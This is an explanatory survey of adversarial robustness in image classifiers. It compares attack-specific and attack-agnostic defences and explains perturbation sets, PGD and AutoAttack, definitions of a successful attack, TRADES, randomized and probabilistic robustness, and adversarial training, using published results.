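# Attack-agnostic adversarial robustness in image classifiers and how it differs from attack-specific defences

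## Attacks, perturbation sets and what a defence may not know

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to see. Zhang, Yao and Sakurai (2024), in *Versatile Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Image Recognition*, show a photograph of a Japanese spaniel that a classifier recognised with 96% confidence but mistook for a colobus monkey after such an alteration.

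In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found ways to produce adversarial examples for neural networks. Many defences followed, and stronger attacks later broke a large number of them.

A defence is attack-specific when its designers built or trained it against named attacks and claim nothing beyond them. It is attack-agnostic when they claim it works without knowledge of the attack. The strength of that claim depends on what "the attack" covers, and the label's meaning varies considerably between papers.

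### How small changes add up

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns a score for every class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1.

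Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is near zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters shows which way to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, and training repeats this adjustment many times. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each of the image's 3,072 numbers increases the loss.

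Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how distance is measured. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single number. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. One change can be smaller than another by the first measure and larger by the second. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives an l-infinity distance of about 0.03 and an l2 distance of about 1.7, while changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 1 on both measures.

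A linear score shows why small changes can do so much damage. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. A shift of 8/255 is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. Each shift raises the score by only about 0.0003, but together they raise it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the shifts would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.017, some 55 times less, which is why random noise is such a weak test.

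In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show that shifting every input by ε can move a linear classifier's score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The l-infinity distance does not depend on n, so an attacker can move the score further on a larger image at the same l-infinity distance. In their experiment, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered by a shift of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable.

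Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its altered version and found that it crosses many regions, and the network follows a different linear rule in each. The arithmetic is correct for linear scores, but for deep networks it is better read as an intuition than as an explanation.

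### The search, the set and the attacker

An attack is a procedure for finding an altered image that the classifier gets wrong. According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), most attacks hold the network fixed and search a fixed set of allowed changes for the one that produces the highest loss. Attacks differ in how they search.

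The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, changing every pixel value by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, computing a new gradient each time and bringing the image back within the allowed changes whenever a step exceeds them. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), combines two versions of PGD that need no hand-chosen step size with two other kinds of attack, one of which, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still lists FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack among the main tests. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which also recur in the literature, look for the smallest change that causes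 an error, whereas PGD looks for the worst change of a given size.

The measured accuracy depends heavily on how good the search is. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than fifty published models. In all but two cases they got a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of the models it was lower by more than 10%. The original tests had missed errors that AutoAttack found. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed change, so testing with attacks can only give an upper bound on it.

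The perturbation set, U(x), contains every altered version of an image x that the attacker may submit. Usually it contains every image within a distance ε of x, where ε is called the budget. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Other sets contain rotated, recoloured or artificially fogged versions of x.

Attacks must be limited in how much they can change an image, because an attacker with no limit could alter it until it really did show something else, and no defence could be expected to withstand that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this point and also asks critics to respect the limit that a defence's designers state. If the designers claim robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5, adversarial examples that meet only some l-infinity limit may be useful to know about, but they do not refute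 the claim.

The threat model consists of the perturbation set and what the attacker knows and can query, though Croce and Hein, like many others, use the term for the set alone. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the scores or the predicted class. NIST notes that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack can work without any queries. The attacker builds a substitute model, attacks it, and submits the resulting images to the real target, which often misclassifies them too.

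Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the defence. In a static attack, researchers make the altered images once, often against another model, and reuse them as a fixed test set. In an adaptive attack, the designer builds the attack with full knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the designer starts only once the defence is completely specified, and that only the threat model restricts the attack. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very little use, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

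Adaptive testing is hard to do well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Researchers also disagree about what "adaptive" means. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) records an exchange with the designers of a defence called Sabre, who took the term to mean running a fixed list of attacks and reporting the worst result. The reply was that hundreds of papers already meet that standard.

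### Keeping up with each new attack

An experiment by Zhang, Yao and Sakurai shows how much an attack-specific defence helps. They trained six networks to clean up altered photographs before classification, each on images from a single attack, and then tested every network against every attack. The photographs came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, for three of the networks. MI-FGSM is a multi-step relative of FGSM that adds momentum, so each step keeps some of the direction of earlier ones.

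| Attack in the test | No defence | Trained on PGD | Trained on MI-FGSM | Trained on C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.8 | 80.7 | 85.7 | 60.4 |
| PGD | 2.4 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 | 64.5 |
| C&W | 0 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 |
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 70.3 |

Each of the three does best on its own attack and worse on the others. The fall from 88.4% to 65.3% is striking because PGD and MI-FGSM are closely related and had the same l-infinity budget here. The test was also mild, since that budget was 0.01, about a third of 8/255, and the attacks targeted the classifier without taking the cleaning network into account. Zhang, Yao and Sakurai mention that saving the altered images to a file and reloading them significantly raised the classifier's accuracy, which suggests that such perturbations can be fragile.

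A defender who works this way needs a new model for every new attack. Zhang, Yao and Sakurai compare this to an antivirus company having to keep updating its database. Cheng, Hussein and colleagues stress in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) that the defender can train only after learning what the attack is, and by then the attacker has had the advantage. Training also takes a lot of computation. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) points to adversarial training, which needs several rounds of gradient computation where ordinary training needs one, because the defender keeps generating new altered images against the current model. Some defenders cannot retrain anything, such as the people considered in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024), who want to protect their own pictures before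 publishing them but have no control over the models that will later process them.

The obvious remedy is to train one model on many attacks at once. Zhang, Yao and Sakurai did this with all six and reached an average accuracy of 86.0%, against 87.1% for a defender who always used the specialist trained on the matching attack. (They also say in their abstract that the combined model beats the PGD specialist on PGD, but in their results it scores lower, 86.8% against 88.4%.) The small loss in average accuracy would be worth accepting if the combined model did as well against new attacks, but there is little evidence on whether it does. Only DeepFool was a held-out attack, meaning one used for testing but not for training. On DeepFool, the combined model scored 80.3%, the specialist trained on AutoAttack alone scored 80.7%, and randomly resizing the image, an older defence, scored 88.9%.

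### Four kinds of ignorance

A defender may lack knowledge of any of four things: the search procedure, the perturbation set, adversarial examples in general, and how much the attacker knows about the defence. A defence that works without knowledge of one may still fail without knowledge of another.

In the mildest case, the defender knows the perturbation set and the budget but not which attack will search the set. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, call their method attack-agnostic in this sense. They count an attack as unknown if it was not used in training, but the altered image must still lie within the budget, and the goal is for the model to make the same prediction on it as on the clean image. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) likewise uses "agnostic attacks" for attacks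 left out of training. It trained on FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM and held out later variants of the same gradient methods. Accuracy varied widely even across these related attacks, with 73.8% on PGD, 72.6% on a held-out version of PGD with an automatic step size, and 47.5% on another held-out variant.

A defender would not need to know the attack in advance if the classifier's loss were low on every image in the perturbation set, because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, no attack restricted to that set could then succeed. In practice nobody can check every image, so defenders train on the images that a particular attack finds.

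Not knowing the perturbation set is more serious. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argue that real attackers are unlikely to restrict themselves to small l-infinity or l2 changes, or to stay with one method. They popularised the phrase "unforeseen attack", which later papers used loosely until Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) defined it in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let S be the set that the defender trains on and T the set that the attacker uses. If T lies inside S, the worst-case loss over T cannot exceed the worst-case loss over S, so a defender who has made the loss over S small is safe. The attack is unforeseen when T strictly contains S. The worst-case loss over T is then at least as large as the loss over S, and measurements on S alone do not show how much larger. Dai and colleagues prove an upper limit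 on the gap, but it depends on how far the network's internal features can move across T, which the defender does not know. To go further, they have to assume that feature movement over S and over T are related.

Distinguishing the search method from the perturbation set resolves at least one apparent contradiction. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* describes adversarial training as typically effective only against the attacks used in training, while Mądry and colleagues report that networks trained on PGD resisted a wide range of other attacks. These claims can both be right, because Mądry and colleagues refer to attacks that search one l-infinity set, while the later paper also considers "unrestricted" attacks that are not limited to such a set.

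Some defenders train without adversarial examples. In *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound*, Chhabra, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) use random noise instead. For each training image, they find the nearest image of a different class and take half the distance to it as the point where the picture would start to look like the other one. They then add noise that stays mostly within that limit and train the network to give the noisy image the same scores that the original network gave the clean one. The method requires no knowledge of any attack, but it fixes a perturbation set and offers no guarantee outside that set.

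The coin-toss arithmetic and an older experiment both give reason for caution. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on random noise, and it misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, while a similar network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%. The result does not transfer directly to Chhabra and colleagues' method, because theirs matches scores rather than labels, but it does show that random noise is a poor substitute for attack images in training.

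Cheng and colleagues also train only on clean images, but their system flags altered images as anomalies rather than trying to classify them correctly. The detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) goes further, requiring knowledge of neither the attack nor the classifier. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match, to compare each image with a fixed set of text descriptions.

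The label "attack-agnostic" usually does not cover the attacker's knowledge of the defence. *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines an attack-agnostic defence as one that works against different types of attack, "even unknown" ones, and tests defence-aware attackers separately. *FlowPure* (2025) shows why separate tests are needed, since the ranking of its two variants in one test would be no guide to their ranking in the other. Both variants purify images, which means processing them to remove perturbations before the classifier sees them. The variant that can draw on examples of known attacks gave the best results when the attacker did not know that the images would be processed. The other variant uses only random noise, and it outperformed earlier purification methods when the attacker knew everything.

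The names for these levels of knowledge also vary between papers. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, trained their defence without any knowledge of attacks and reported separate results for "grey-box" attackers, who know the classifier but not the defence, and "white-box" attackers, who know both. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, a "white-box" attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the defence. The two papers' white-box results are therefore not directly comparable, because only the first paper's white-box attacker knows about the defence.

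## The goal that the prediction stays the same

A defender who does not know the attack still has to define success. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, whose Meta Invariance Defence trains on some attacks and is tested on others, write the goal as an equation:

C(E(x_adv)) = C(E(x))

x is the clean image and x_adv is the altered one. E is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, and C turns those features into a prediction. The equation is not specific to one attack, since x_adv only has to lie within the budget ε.

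The equation leaves out "for every x_adv". Without this condition the goal would be trivial, because the clean image is itself within the budget and always gets the same prediction. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the full condition, that h(x') = h(x) for every x' within distance ε of x, where h is the whole classifier. This covers every attack that respects the budget, but leaves a huge number of images to check. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so there can be 17^3072 images to check around a single image, a number with about 3,780 digits.

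The goal is usually that the predicted class, the one with the highest score, stays the same. "Prediction" could also mean the full list of scores, but requiring all of them to stay exactly the same would be far stricter. The share of images that meet the usual goal is the classifier's prediction stability. The equation does not include the image's true class.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

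Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction with. Write c(x) for the true class of x. An attacker who submits x' succeeds

- by prediction change, if h(x') ≠ h(x);
- by corrupted instance, if h(x') ≠ c(x);
- by error region, if h(x') ≠ c(x').

The goal is that the classifier's prediction stays the same when the image is perturbed. Robust accuracy instead uses the corrupted-instance definition, as Mądry and colleagues do, because it compares every prediction with the label of the original image.

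The definitions coincide under two assumptions. If the clean prediction is right, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change is the same as corrupted instance. If the alteration does not change the true class, then c(x') = c(x), and corrupted instance is the same as error region. Both assumptions are reasonable for a faint change to a photograph that the classifier already gets right. But every practical classifier gets some clean images wrong, and some changes within a budget alter the true class, as later experiments with human labels showed.

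Without these assumptions, the definitions can give very different answers. Diochnos and colleagues study a problem in which the inputs are random strings of bits and the true answer is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose only two bits matter, but the classifier returns "yes" only when those two and 18 others are 1. It returns "no" almost always and is wrong on about a quarter of inputs. The classifier looks very robust under the prediction-change definition, because changing a "no" to a "yes" means setting all 20 bits to 1, which takes about ten flips on average. But setting just the two bits that matter makes the true answer "yes" while the classifier still returns "no", and this takes about one flip on average. The corrupted-instance definition gives an average of about 7.75 flips, because a quarter of the inputs need none and the rest need slightly more than ten.

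Conversely, a perfect classifier can score very badly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into strips as wide as the budget, with the true class alternating from one strip to the next. An attacker can therefore move nearly every input into a strip of the other class. The paper uses the corrupted-instance definition to compare a perfect classifier with one that always returns "positive". The table shows the share of inputs on which an attacker succeeds, and adds results for the other two definitions, which follow from the same set-up.

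| Definition | Perfect classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 100% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | 100% | 50% |
| Error region | 0% | 100% |

The perfect classifier changes its prediction exactly when the true class changes, but two of the definitions count that change as a failure. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition. This definition is hard to apply in practice because altered images usually have no labels, so c(x') is unknown, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. They use the corrupted-instance definition instead, as do most tests of image classifiers.

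### Stability without accuracy

A classifier that returns "frog" for every image meets the matching objective at any budget and against any attack, but on a test set with ten equally common classes it is right only one time in ten. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to measures based on prediction change, which a network can satisfy by always making the same mistake.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues avoid this outcome in training, though their equation does not exclude it. They add a loss that compares predictions with the true labels, and they match the features of altered images to those that a separate, fixed network computes from the clean images. They also report accuracy against the true labels, which does not directly measure whether predictions on clean and altered images agree.

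To see how stability relates to accuracy, suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean test images correctly. Its prediction is stable for 700 of the images, meaning that no allowed change to the image alters it, and 660 of those stable predictions are correct. The other 40 stable predictions are wrong, 240 predictions are correct but unstable, and 60 are both wrong and unstable.

| | Right when clean | Wrong when clean | Total |
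|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Unstable | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Prediction stability is 70%, but robust accuracy is 66% because 40 of the 700 stable predictions are wrong. Robust accuracy can't be calculated exactly from stability and clean accuracy alone, because with 700 stable predictions and 100 errors on clean images, anywhere from 600 to 700 predictions could be both stable and correct.

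The robust error, the share of images for which some allowed change gives a wrong prediction, is 34%. Zhang, Xing and colleagues split this kind of error into two parts. An image counts towards it either because the classifier is wrong on the clean version or because the classifier is right on the clean version and some change makes it wrong. No image can belong to both groups, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

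The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within the budget of its decision boundary, where the prediction switches. In the example, the clean error is 10% and the boundary error is 24%. The boundary error excludes the 60 images that are both wrong and unstable, because the clean error already includes them.

The same split suggests a way to train. Zhang, Xing and colleagues call their method TRADES and explain it for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The sign of a score f(x) gives the prediction. The method minimises the average of

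φ(f(x)y) + max φ(f(x)f(x')/λ),

where the maximum is over all x' within the budget, and φ is a smooth loss that is large when the number inside it is negative. The product f(x)y is positive when the clean prediction is right, so the first term rewards accuracy. The product f(x)f(x') is positive when the clean and altered images get the same prediction, so the second term is the matching objective in a form that a network can train on. The number λ sets the balance. In the example with strips, a very large λ leads to the perfect classifier, while a λ close to zero leads to the one that always returns "positive". Giving all the weight to stability therefore produces the constant classifier.

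### Why robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy

An attacker who may alter an image by up to ε may also leave it unchanged. An image therefore counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets the clean version right, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. This limit applies only when the perturbation set includes the clean image. If the set contained only versions with a fixed amount of fog, for instance, robust accuracy could be higher, because a classifier might do better on foggy images than on clear ones.

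Published tables sometimes appear to break the rule. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report 64.48% accuracy on clean images and 69.88% on images altered by PGD. They generated the altered images in advance with the fixed network and reused them as a static test set. Such a test checks one altered version of each image and ignores the clean version, so its score can rise when an alteration corrects a wrong prediction. In the 1,000-image example, an attack that corrected all 60 wrong and unstable predictions and changed none of the right ones would produce a score of 96%, although robust accuracy would still be 66%.

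The 69.88% is a valid measurement of accuracy on those particular images, but the clean accuracy gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Why some perturbation set is necessary

The goal is meaningful only for a specified set of allowed changes. If an attacker could turn a photograph of a cat into any other image, including a photograph of a truck, the classifier would have to give both photographs the same class. This would apply to every pair of images, so only a constant classifier would meet the goal. In general, a classifier fails the goal for an image if the image's perturbation set contains even one image with a different predicted class.

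Izza and Marques-Silva prove that every non-constant classifier on real-valued inputs has some input whose prediction changes within the budget ε, however small ε is. A robustness goal therefore cannot require stability at every input. To prove this, they draw a line between two inputs with different predictions. The prediction has to switch somewhere along the line, and an input at the switch is not stable for any ε.

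Their simplest example is a single-input classifier, fitted to five training points, that switches class at about 0.6946. The training point at 0.7 is stable under changes smaller than about 0.0054. The classifier would therefore pass a robustness test on the training data for changes below that size, although an arbitrarily small change can switch the class of an input at 0.6946.

Restricting pixels to the 256 levels used in ordinary image files changes little. Any CIFAR-10 image can become any other in at most 255 steps, none of which changes any pixel value by more than one level. If the two images have different predicted classes, at least one step changes the prediction. So for some image, the prediction can change within an l-infinity budget of 1/255.

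For image classifiers, Izza and Marques-Silva go too far in concluding that efforts to certify robustness are futile. A certificate normally covers one particular image, and an image exactly on a decision boundary may look like nothing a user would ever submit. They reply that a model of likely inputs makes other inputs improbable but does not exclude them. That is a fair warning about guarantees for all inputs, but it does not invalidate a proof for a given photograph.

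Researchers who want stability to hold across the whole classifier have to weaken the requirement. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stability only for inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds some level δ, and looks for the smallest δ at which the requirement holds. Raising δ makes the requirement easier to meet but excludes more inputs. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) instead adds an extra output for inputs that the network cannot certify as stable. Two nearby images can then never receive different ordinary classes, though one may receive the extra output. A constant classifier that always gives the extra output would meet this condition, so researchers also have to measure accuracy.

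In some spaces, even a fairly small budget is enough to change nearly every classifier's prediction on most inputs. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, study spaces where almost every point is close to any set that contains half of the probability, a property called concentration of measure. They divide the predicted classes into two groups that each cover a substantial part of the space. Almost every input is then close to both groups, so a small change can move it to a different prediction. In an n-dimensional space of this kind, scaled to a size of about 1, changes of order 1/√n can alter the prediction on 99% of inputs if no class covers more than 99% of the space.

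Diochnos and colleagues studied random bit strings using the error-region definition. With strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker can raise the error of any classifier from 1% to 50% by flipping about 117 bits, and to 99% by flipping about 234. These results hold for specific mathematical distributions, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated in the same way, so their theorem does not set a limit on the budget for photographs.

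### Classifiers that use randomness

Some defences add random noise to the image or inside the network for each prediction. The matching equation then no longer works as written. Suppose a classifier returns "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1 on both the clean and the altered image. The attack has had no effect, but separate predictions on the two images agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

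*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares the probabilities of the predictions. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of classes. It is 0 in the cat-and-dog example. For a classifier without randomness, it is 0 when the predictions match and 1 when they differ, so the new definition includes the old one as a special case.

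This version of the goal leads to a simple guarantee. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) define the error on an image as the probability of a wrong prediction. If no allowed change moves the output distribution by more than a total variation distance of t, then the probability of a wrong prediction cannot rise by more than t either. Averaged over all images, the robust error is at most the clean error plus t. (They write ε for this quantity, which here stands for the budget.)

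Adding Gaussian noise to the image gives such a t without knowledge of the network. For an l2 budget of α and noise with standard deviation σ, t is 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ equals α, t is about 0.38. If σ is twice α, t falls to about 0.20, but the network then has to classify much noisier images. Pinot and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 models reached a clean accuracy above 0.82 and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against l2 changes of size 0.5.

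A guarantee about average predictions is weaker than one about every prediction. If an altered image has a 20% chance of producing an error each time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one error. A classifier that ignores the image and picks a class at random has t = 0, so even here stability is only useful if the classifier is also accurate.

### Stability under most changes

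Another weaker goal is that the prediction stays the same under most changes instead of all of them. Wang and colleagues argue that this suits cases where the changes are random. Their example is a network that classifies disease from medical scans containing random noise from imperfect equipment. One network might keep its prediction under every allowed change on 80% of the scans but often fail under random noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that gives the right answer under 95% of random changes overall, even if it keeps its prediction under every allowed change on far fewer scans.

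*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a training method that aims at robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". This property is now called probabilistic robustness. Measuring it requires choosing both a perturbation set and a probability distribution over that set, but an attacker need not sample from it.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods for this purpose, using 229 models. It measures probabilistic robustness as the average probability that a random change leaves the prediction right, counting only images that the classifier gets right without any change. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and the heading gives the maximum change per pixel value. AT-PR is a variant of adversarial training that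 looks for altered images surrounded by large regions of further errors.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Random noise, 0.03 | Random noise, 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.0 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 44.01 |

The ordinary network shows most clearly that a prediction can survive most perturbations but not all of them. Random noise of up to 0.03 leaves 97.64% of its correct predictions unchanged on average, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. Training with noise improves the result under noise but doesn't help against AutoAttack. Adversarial training helps with both, and *PRBench* describes the gain in probabilistic robustness as coming "for free". That gain extends to other kinds of noise. With Laplace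 noise at a setting of 0.12, the network trained on PGD scored 91.29%, compared with 65.16% for one trained on Laplace noise.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but the scores under noise do not reflect this because they leave out images that the classifier gets wrong when clean. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy gives the average share of the whole test set that a network classifies correctly both without noise and with it. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is about 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the network trained on PGD. At 0.12, the ordinary network falls to 44.6%, below the other network's 79.5%. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile against random noise therefore depends on the noise level.

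*PRBench* argues that being "robustly wrong" is not a meaningful kind of robustness, which is a good reason to leave out images that the classifier gets wrong from the start. It reports that the code of Robey and colleagues appears to count these images. But leaving them out does not solve the problem of the constant classifier. A network that returns "frog" for every image stays right on all the frogs under any noise, so it would get a perfect score for probabilistic robustness.

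## Adversarial training against one attack

Adversarial training is the usual defence against a known attack. The defender generates altered images against the current model, most often with PGD, and trains the model to classify them correctly. The resulting defence is only partly attack-specific. A network trained on PGD usually resists other attacks that search the same perturbation set, but it often fails against attacks that use perturbations outside that set.

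### The objective and the search

Mądry and colleagues write the defender's goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its true class, L for the loss, S for the set of allowed changes and E for the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change in S that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the defender's search for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. The formula specifies the allowed changes but not the attack used to find them. Unlike the matching equation, it also includes the true class, so a classifier that gives every image the same label does badly on it.

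Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. Each step applies the update

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image, α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps, all on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. For each training image, the procedure runs as follows:

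1. Shift every value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that is now more than 8 from the original, or outside the brightness scale, to the nearest allowed value.
5. After seven rounds of steps 2 to 4, adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting image.

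Suppose a value is 100 in the original image and starts at 105. Two upward steps take it to 107 and then 109, and the fourth step of the procedure cuts it back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 106. Because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, it moves every value by the full step, however small the gradient. This suits the l-infinity distance, which limits each value separately.

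The fifth step uses the gradient at a single image, although the defender wants to lower the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when the image is an exact maximiser. Neither condition generally holds for neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

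### Why training on one search can stop others

A network that resists PGD might still fail on allowed images that PGD never finds. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few test images, starting from 100,000 random points for each. The runs reached many different local maxima of the loss, and the changes they made to an image were nearly at right angles to one another. But the final losses were all similar, with no outliers. If all the maxima have similar losses, an attacker gains little by reaching a different one. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but accepted that isolated maxima with higher losses might exist.

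The table shows how their CIFAR-10 network, trained on seven-step PGD, did against other attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8 |
| PGD, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2 |
| PGD, transferred from an ordinary network | 86.0 |

Most of these attacks closely resemble the one used in training, so the table alone is weak support for the conjecture. AutoAttack is a better test because it came three years later and includes the gradient-free Square Attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, lists a network from Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy, less than two points below the 20-step PGD figure. The two networks may not be identical, as the listed one has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. Four other defences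 on the leaderboard score below 2% under AutoAttack.

The method also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they learned to classify accurately under ordinary training.

### Training on a single step

PGD takes much more computation than FGSM, which needs only one gradient to produce an altered image. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and measured the following accuracies (in per cent) on CIFAR-10.

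| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on FGSM is almost perfect against FGSM but fails against PGD, even though both attacks search the same set of allowed changes. It also does better on the altered images than on the clean ones, which is suspicious. FGSM uses the true class to choose its direction, and a single step produces so narrow a range of changes that the network can learn to recognise the class from the change itself. This is called label leaking. Researchers later found that robustness to PGD can also collapse suddenly partway through single-step training, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

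The problem is less severe when the allowed perturbation is smaller, because the loss is then often close to linear across the whole set of allowed images and FGSM ends up near the image PGD would have found. Later methods also made fast training workable at 8/255. RobustBench lists two of them at 43.21% and 43.93% robust accuracy, roughly the same as the network from Mądry and colleagues, with a smaller architecture. Training with little compute can therefore work, but a high score against the training attack is not evidence that it did.

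### Leaving the perturbation set

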